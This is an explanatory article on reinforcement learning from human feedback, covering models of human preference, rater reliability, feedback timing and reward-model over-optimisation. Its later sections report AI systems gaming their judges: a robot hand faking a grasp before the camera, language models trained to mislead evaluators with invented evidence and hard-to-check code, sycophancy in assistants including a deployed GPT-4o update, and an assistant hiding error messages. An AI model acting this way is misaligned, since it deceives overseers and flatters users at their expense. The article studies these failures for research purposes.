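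The same mistakes cause errors when an algorithm treats them as noise. When Chan and colleagues applied the noisy-rational model to simulated people with other biases, the results were sometimes worse than keeping the initial guess. In one grid world, a short-sighted person went for a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away to notice. The algorithm inferred that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more. Modeling the right type of bias often helped considerably, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Each simulated person had a single, known bias, while real people have many at once.

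### Reward collected or regret?

The fifth assumption concerns what people mean by their answers. In Christiano's method, as in most later work on comparisons, the algorithm assumes that a person prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They propose a model based on *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

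regret = V\*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the return from a state under the best policy. In place of the difference in rewards, the choice formula then uses the difference in regret, and the clip with less regret is the more likely choice.

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its charger and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes 2 steps towards the charger, and in the other, 2 steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

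A clip can also end just before the consequences occur. Knox and colleagues imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet touching it, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car loses reward during its clip, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first.

Choices based on summed rewards also leave out information the learner needs. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But if the robot gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, its best policy is to avoid the charger for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues proved that perfect data from people who judge by regret are always enough to find a reward with the right best policies, whereas data from people who judge by sums may not be.

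To learn how people choose, the researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare clips from a delivery game. Players gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for running into a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each ordinary step, depending on the road surface. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the sum model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies.

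The regret model requires more of people, however. They have to recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is realistic in a delivery game with known rules but not in sepsis treatment. In games of chance, the model also assumes that people prefer a good decision that turns out badly to a bad one that turns out well by luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by the decision or by the outcome, depending on their training and how they are asked.

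A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The network then learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one, and the algorithm uses that as the reward. In the charger example, it would give 0 for a step towards the charger and −2 for a step away. These rewards still work in that room but, like a reward for steps to the right, they fail if someone moves the charger.

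The dispute may matter less for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites work showing that the main method for training language models on human feedback follows from either model. It also acknowledges that the sum model remains attractive because it is simpler and has more research behind it.

In the same paper, the researchers tried to change the people instead of the algorithm. They showed people the quantity they should use according to a model, trained them to use it, or reworded the question. Rewording had mixed results. Showing people the sum or the regret requires a known reward, so it can't help directly when the reward is what researchers are trying to learn. Training could carry over to new tasks, but it only teaches people to express their preferences in a form the algorithm can use, so someone who doesn't foresee a crash will still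 approve of the drive that leads to it.

### Whose preferences count?

Hong and colleagues note that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. Developers often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward, which treats disagreement between people as inconsistency in one person.

Suppose 60 of 100 passengers always prefer a fast ride and 40 always prefer a gentle one. The pooled data look like those of one person who picks the fast ride 60% of the time, and with β at 1 the formula gives a reward gap of 0.41. An agent that maximises this reward drives fast every time. The learned reward represents a firm disagreement between passengers as a mild preference for speed, and the recorded choices don't show whether fast rides make the 40 slightly uncomfortable or ill.

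Pooled preferences may not fit any reward at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank routes A, B and C as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two thirds of people prefer route A to route B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With β at 1, each majority implies a reward gap of 0.69. The three gaps lead from A back to A, so they must add up to zero, but here they add up to 2.08. The algorithm can do no better than give all three routes the same reward and predict an even split on every question, even though everyone has a clear favourite. More data or more careful raters would not help.

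Even a perfect way of combining people's answers reflects only the people who gave them. A passenger rating a ride may not notice, or may not care, that the car passed too close to a cyclist. If all the ratings come from passengers, the cyclist's safety counts only as far as they take it into account.

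## How reliable are people as teachers and judges?

Passengers who ignore a cyclist give biased ratings even if they apply their own standards without error. Real trainers, raters and robot operators also make errors in applying theirs, and researchers have measured many of these errors.

### The same step, praised and punished

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). The dog's moves were scripted. In the first two rounds, it walked through the forbidden area, took a safe detour or took the best path, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

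Workers gave the first step of that detour an average score of +9.8 if their dog had been behaving badly, −18.3 if it had been taking the detour all along, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best path. The difference between the two negative scores could be due to chance.

Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. This is a problem for TAMER, which learns one predicted rating for each action and here gets contradictory ones. MacGlashan and colleagues propose treating feedback as an estimate of the action's *advantage*, which is how much better it is than what the agent currently does:

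A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return under the current policy. Suppose three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. If a dog always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4. Once the dog has learned to take the best route, the middle one has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. A trainer who praises the dog for taking the middle route early and punishes it for the same choice later is therefore consistent.

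The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. It also works when trainers give less feedback as training goes on. When the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer is correct to give no feedback.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only three. In one test, the TAMER robot had received many quick rewards for standing still. When it then got only one, it drove off, because one reward was less than it had learned to expect. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used strategies that suit COACH, so these results don't show how well COACH works with ordinary trainers.

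### More praise than blame

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined records of 46 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill. Forty-five of them gave more praise than blame, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more praise than blame.

This doesn't harm TAMER, which considers only the next rating, but an agent that adds up ratings can keep repeating a loop to collect positive ones. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. The agent will reach the goal only if doing so is worth more than that. If γ is 1, no finite reward for reaching the goal is large enough.

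Knox and Stone trained new agents to maximise the sum of the ratings predicted by reward models learned from 19 of the car trainers. With the discount factor γ at 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. But these trainers had been teaching an agent that maximised only the next rating, and they might have rated differently if they had seen the loops.

Knox and Stone tested this in a second experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They had 42 online workers train a simulated robot to navigate a small maze, with γ, the weight the robot gave to future ratings, set anywhere from 0 to 1. The higher γ was, the less often the robot reached the goal. Trainers tried to adapt, and most of those with γ at 0.99 or 1 punished more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 learned reward models contained a loop that earned more praise than punishment,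 including half of those from trainers who had mostly punished.

One remedy is to set γ to 0, as TAMER does. The agent then learns which steps the trainer likes but not what they are for, so it can't work out a new route if the usual one is blocked. Another is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, without ending the episode, so that reaching the goal no longer stops the praise. If the direct route earns 0.8 per step and a pointless loop earns 0.5, the agent does best by reaching the goal again and again.

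Knox and Stone found that this second remedy reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. But praise still caused trouble when the agent updated its estimates mainly for places near its current position, as agents in large environments often have to do.

### Late, missing and misread feedback

A trainer's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. MacGlashan's robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it took 6 to 24 more actions before the feedback arrived. COACH applies the feedback to the action six steps earlier and, less strongly, to the actions before it.

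In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when an observer has several faults at once. They simulated the observer in a maze with a program that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The feedback could arrive up to two steps late and was sometimes missing, and in some tests it stopped after 30 episodes.

The researchers first added this feedback to the task's own reward. The agent then did better than one without an observer when the feedback was on time, but not when it was late.

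DQN-TAMER keeps the two signals apart. One network learns Q, the return expected from the task's reward, and another learns H, the feedback expected from the observer. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight on the observer, α_h, starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and below 0.01 after 50,000. Early on, the agent follows the observer to its first successes, and later it relies on the reward. The agent kept improving after the observer left, while an agent trained on feedback alone stopped improving. This remedy works only when the human input serves as guidance, because a separate reward has to take over.

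In a demonstration, a person trained a small robot car to get through a maze by making faces at it. The software misread about 15% of expressions as the opposite of what the person meant, but the car still learned the route. If such errors are random, they reduce the average signal to 70% of its proper strength (0.85 − 0.15) but don't reverse it. It would be harder to correct for a trainer who consistently smiled at the wrong moments.

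Most of this evidence comes from simulated observers, a common weakness in the field. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) point out that even B-Pref, a benchmark designed to include human errors such as short-sightedness, does not base those errors on human data. They argue that a realistic model must vary with the person and the situation, and change over time. The dog experiment supports at least the last point.

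### What agreement shows

The reliability of people who judge finished work, such as a chatbot's answers, is harder to measure because often nobody knows the right verdict. Researchers usually measure how often raters agree instead.

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group, whose answers the company did not use for training, agreed about 77%. Anthropic reported the same year that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Those raters were judging much weaker models than today's, so the figures may not apply to current work.

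Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 73% corresponds to a q of about 84%, and agreement of 63% to about 76%. If q is 84%, the majority of three raters is right about 93% of the time, so collecting several labels for each question helps a lot.

But the formula gives the same 73% if each rater is right only 16% of the time, so the agreement rate can't distinguish raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong. If all raters wrongly think that longer answers are more accurate, they may agree nearly every time, and a majority vote among a hundred of them will repeat the error.

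Low agreement doesn't have to mean carelessness either. Suppose half the raters want short answers and half want thorough ones, and each applies their own standard perfectly. Two raters picked at random will then agree about half the time, the same as if they had tossed coins. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish these raters from coin-tossers, who would often change their answers. Repeating questions can't reveal an error the raters share, though. Finding one takes an outside check, such as booting the computer after a robot has inserted a memory card to see whether it works.

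### Is comparing easier than rating?

Researchers often say that people find comparisons easier and more reliable than scores. In *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Heidelberg University, 2019), Stefan Riezler complained that they usually offer no evidence for this.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had tested the claim in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. They asked students fluent in German and English to judge machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Both groups saw some items twice.

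The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If two answers are equally common, 62% agreement gives an alpha of 0.24. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement and used it to improve a translation system. They scored the system by BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

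| | 5-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after standardising each rater's scores | 0.28 | Not applicable |
| The same, after also dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.39 (5 of 14 kept) |
| Average agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| How easy raters found the task (10 = very easy) | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

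Raters found comparing slightly easier than rating. They also agreed with themselves more often when comparing, but that difference could be due to chance. Agreement between raters was almost the same for both tasks. Standardising the ratings, by adjusting for each rater's average and spread, helped because some people score more generously than others.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites figures of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons to show that ratings are more reliable. That conclusion depends on which raters the researchers dropped. When they instead kept all the raters and dropped the translations that caused the most disagreement, comparisons scored slightly higher, at 0.35 against 0.32 for ratings.

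However, ratings were more useful for training. The reward model trained on ratings correlated more strongly with an independent measure of translation quality (0.22 in absolute value) than the one trained on comparisons (0.13). One likely reason is that two scores carry more information than a choice between two translations. For example, someone who finds both translations terrible can're express that in a comparison, but can give both low ratings.

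More reliable ratings did not improve the translations. Dropping the inconsistent raters raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1. Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on perfectly consistent, computer-generated scores for the same translations, and the system reached 28.2. With unlimited scores of that kind, it reached 32.5. At this scale, the shortage of feedback limited the system far more than noise in the feedback did.

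Much larger amounts of poor feedback can still be useless. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers tried and failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by shoppers of translated product titles. The same methods worked on simulated ratings, so the researchers blamed the shoppers' ratings. Random mistakes should partly average out over so many ratings, so perhaps many of them reflected something other than the translation, such as what shoppers thought of the product.

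Finer scales may also be less of a problem than they seem. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), some crowdworkers judged a robot's behaviour as good or bad, while others gave it a score. Those who gave scores were less consistent when they judged the same behaviour again, but the difference disappeared when the researchers ignored small mismatches.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that comparing is generally more reliable than rating. Comparing has a clearer advantage in live training, because someone who compares two attempts can't overpraise both and doesn't have to keep the same standard from one hour to the next. In a batch of finished work, standardising each rater's scores can remove much of the effect of their generosity, and the learner may then get more from scores than from comparisons.

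Making comparisons is probably safer than writing a reward, though these studies did not give the same people both tasks. About half of Booth's experts wrote a reward that failed in at least one layout. A mistake in a written reward affects every step of training, whereas a careless comparison is only one of hundreds. This advantage disappears if the raters share the mistaken belief that the designer would have written into the reward.

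### Operators who are unsure

A robot operator's reliability can change within a single attempt. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. Operators' movements were similar when they picked up the knot but varied much more in the parts that needed precision.

HIL-SERL mixes the operator's data with the robot's own in the same way in every situation. Zhao and colleagues instead propose SiLRI, which stays close to the operator only where the operator is consistent. One network learns the operator's average action β(s) in each state and how much it varies. The policy π is then trained to minimise

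[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / [λ(s) + 1]

The first term favours actions with a high estimated return, and the second penalises departures from the operator's average action. The weight λ(s) rises when the robot departs from that action by more than the operator's own variation allows, and falls towards zero otherwise. Copying the operator gets 90% of the weight when λ is 9 and none when λ is 0, where the robot relies only on its own estimates.

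SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. After training on the knot task, SiLRI succeeded in all 15 tests and HIL-SERL in none. A robot that only imitated the operator learned quickly at first, but its success rate fell to 40% during training as more poor corrections came in. On another task, giving imitation a fixed weight also led to fast early progress followed by a drop.

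The researchers also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one at pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. After about an hour, SiLRI succeeded around 74% of the time and was fairly stable across operators. Pure imitation averaged 63%, and the lower end of its confidence range was 40%. Training operators therefore matters most when the robot simply copies them, though two people are too few to say how much.

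SiLRI measures whether operators are consistent, but consistency doesn't prove accuracy in operators any more than it does in raters. An operator who always takes the same needless detour looks reliable, so the robot will at first stay close to the detour. Conversely, an operator's movements may vary because several are equally good. Staying close to a consistent operator can help, though, when the reward omits something, such as the order of movements in the lid-fitting task.

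### Corrections that come too late

Zhao and colleagues found that operators who step in at every small mistake slow training down, because the policy comes to depend on their help. Waiting too long to step in also causes problems. The researchers gave operators a standard procedure for deciding when to intervene.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies operators who take over late, and so teach the robot to recover from trouble but not to avoid it. In the paper's driving simulations, operators sometimes reacted too slowly and sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

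In one experiment on the effect of delay, a simulated humanoid was trained to imitate corrections that came early, at an average time or late, with the same amount of data in each case. It scored 4,165 with early corrections, 3,714 with average timing and 3,343 with late corrections. A program made the corrections because the humanoid was too hard for a person to control, so the experiment shows the effect of delay but not how late people usually are.

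Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), uses the timing of each takeover as evidence. It assumes the operator steps in when recent mistakes add up to more than the operator will tolerate. Afterwards the operator rates how late the takeover was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that could no longer be avoided.

Suppose the operator took over during one stretch of driving at level 3, but did not take over during another at level 2. The mistakes in the first stretch must have exceeded 3, while those in the second stayed at or below 2, so the first was worse. From many such pairs, a network learns a penalty for each action, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as for comparisons between video clips. The policy then learns to avoid actions with high penalties everywhere and to copy the operator where the operator took over.

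People supervised a simulated car in three traffic settings. On a busy motorway, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of drives with LfDI, compared with 85% when it only imitated the corrections. The failure rate was 83% when it trained on 2,200 comparisons between stretches of driving, about as many as there were takeovers. At a roundabout, the failure rate fell from 36% to 24%. At a junction, it fell only from 45% to 40%, and the car completed about as many turns as before.

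Part of the motorway result came from extra drives that nobody supervised, in which the program automatically labelled every crash as level 4. Without these drives, the failure rate was 50%. The result also depended on the operators' reports of their own lateness. When the researchers replaced those reports with the level of delay they had asked the operators to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%.

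## What happens when a system is trained hard against a fallible judge?

Most studies of rater reliability measure how often people misjudge ordinary behaviour. When a system trains on people's approval, its behaviour stops being ordinary, because training favours whatever people approve of, even when they approve by mistake. Even a rare mistake can therefore do great damage if the system learns behaviour that triggers it. Common mistakes may do little damage if they don't favour any particular behaviour.

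### Errors that training can find

Suppose a language model writes answers for a judge to score. One answer in a hundred is bad but always fools the judge into scoring it above every good answer. The judge makes no other mistakes, so a test on randomly chosen answers would put the judge's accuracy at 99%. But the judge does much worse when picking the best of several answers:

| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking a bad one |
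|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being bad, and the judge picks a bad answer whenever the batch contains one. With 100 answers, the chance that it picks a bad one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Researchers call choosing the answer the judge scores highest *best-of-n sampling*. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely in the next round, and it can do this many times.

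Random errors are much less harmful. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. A perfect judge's pick from 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer. The noisy judge's pick is 1.8 standard deviations better, and averaging the scores of ten such judges raises this to 2.4. But if the bad answers fool all ten judges, averaging leaves the chance of picking one at 63%.

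Averaging many evaluators' judgments can't remove an error they all share. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Every evaluator watching the video could have made the same mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

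### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model adds errors of its own, because it learns to imitate the judge from a limited number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained hard against such a reward model. Having people score every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

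The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

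The labels contained no random errors, because the answer with the higher gold score always won. Gao and colleagues also showed that ordinary random error in the reward model could not explain the fall. If the error is independent of quality and both follow a bell curve, then on average

share of any extra score that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This share is always positive, so a higher score should mean a better answer on average. Average quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors are of another kind, such as rare but very large ones.

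Later work has confirmed the pattern and extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers did not cure it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

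√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model of 70 billion parameters. It implies that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence, so collecting more comparisons helps more and more slowly.

All three studies used an AI model in place of human judges and treated its judgments as correct. The results therefore show how far training can exploit a poor imitation of the judge, but not what happens when the judge is wrong.

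### When evaluators accept more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge a language model's work on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

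The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, and the other on the judgements of evaluators who had assessed similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The reward matched an individual student's verdicts almost as well as another student's verdicts did.

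Training made people approve of more answers but hardly made the answers more correct:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

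The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The reading model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers, whereas before training it had contradicted itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so the students relied on tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The corresponding program written before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to spot.

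When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators were short of time. Developers now use much fuller sets of tests as the reward for programming, which removes the weakness shown in the third row. Coding agents still do better on tests they can see than on hidden ones, though. The reading results are more worrying for work that no program can check.

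### Telling people what they want to hear

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they need an honest answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They looked for a cause in the human comparisons of answers that developers use for training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

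The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, was tested on 266 common misconceptions. In 95% of cases, it gave a higher score to a persuasive answer that agreed with the user than to a short correction. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but it scored lower 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. People also preferred these explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

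Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model, but best-of-n sampling with the same model reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were only part of the cause.

Newer evidence suggests that training on human preferences contributes less to sycophancy than many researchers assumed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. Once the models had learned to imitate good replies, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

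The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial assistants may differ. The finding also doesn't rule out human input in general as a source of sycophancy, because people write many of the replies that models imitate. Other replies come from earlier models, which may have learned sycophancy from people's preferences.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the comparisons according to whether the user deserved agreement. Overall, in three datasets, the more agreeable answer was preferred only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points and was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points. In a dataset from five countries, designed to capture diverse values, the less agreeable answer had a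 slight advantage for such claims.

The best-known case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

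The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because trial users liked it. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that it has become too eager to please them. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process.

In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is the problem of delayed rewards again. A user can rate a reply within seconds, but the harm from bad advice may take months to appear.

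### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even careful, consistent evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this case mathematically. In one example, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can add an option that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt.

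Installing the driver alone is worth 1. If the second installation also succeeds, the total is 11. If it fails openly, the total is −4, and if it fails and the assistant hides the error, the total is −5. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees nothing in the log about the second program thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. Such a log then looks worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than an open failure. The average returns are:

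| What the assistant does | True return | Return as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this evaluator's comparisons therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the evaluator dislikes hidden errors and suspects them half the time. Training stops rewarding this only when the evaluator suspects hidden errors more than 5/6 of the time (83%).

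A more suspicious evaluator can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the driver. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5. The assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because doing so shows the evaluator that it isn't hiding anything.

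Lang and colleagues proved that training against a fallible judge goes wrong in two basic ways. Their theorem applies when what the evaluator observes depends only on what happened, with no randomness. Suppose the learned policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the evaluator must overestimate the learned policy more than the best one (*deceptive inflation*), or the learned policy must give up real value to avoid being underestimated (*overjustification*), or both. More data can't help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

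An algorithm could try to correct for what the evaluator can't see. This correction led to the best policy in three of four simulated tests where the algorithm knew exactly what the evaluator believed. It failed in the example in the table because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so some rewards that score discarding errors higher fit the evaluator's choices perfectly. Outside a simulation, somebody would also have to find out what evaluators believe about events they didn't see.

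### Ways to limit the damage

The most common safeguard keeps the trained model close to its starting point, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the two models. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

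A strict limit on KL divergence also restricts how much quality can improve. In the best-of-100 example, the designer would have to limit the divergence to about 0.14 to guarantee that the bad answers make up no more than 10% of the output. By the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved, quality could then improve by at most about half a standard deviation, compared with 2.5 standard deviations when a perfect judge chooses from 100 answers.

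Another safeguard is to keep collecting feedback during training. Without it, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent sometimes learned endless rallies. But new comparisons don't help if people misjudge the new behaviour too. The deceptive robot hand emerged even though people supplied new comparisons throughout training.

A designer can also lower the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest score. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second has the higher average, but this rule picks the first. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods reduced over-optimisation. The method depends on the models giving different scores to bad answers. If the same trick fooled the people who labelled the training data for all three models, each model may give an answer that uses it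 a 9.

Only better judging can reduce the judge's own mistakes, and two methods aim to provide it. In *critique*, a language model points out possible flaws in an answer before a person judges it. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues found the opposite with a single model arguing for its own answer. The results may differ because an opponent in a debate has a reason to expose false claims.

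However, Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary mistakes may miss the ones a system still makes after being trained against a judge who uses that aid.

### Can a flawed judge still be better than a formula?

An imperfect learned reward can still be worth using, because written rewards have flaws too. On Christiano and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 computer-generated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the written reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave more credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked much better than computer-generated ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The written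 reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful.

The backflip is a more direct comparison. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward for it. The robot learned to flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on less than an hour of human feedback. The researchers judged elegance by impression and did not measure it.

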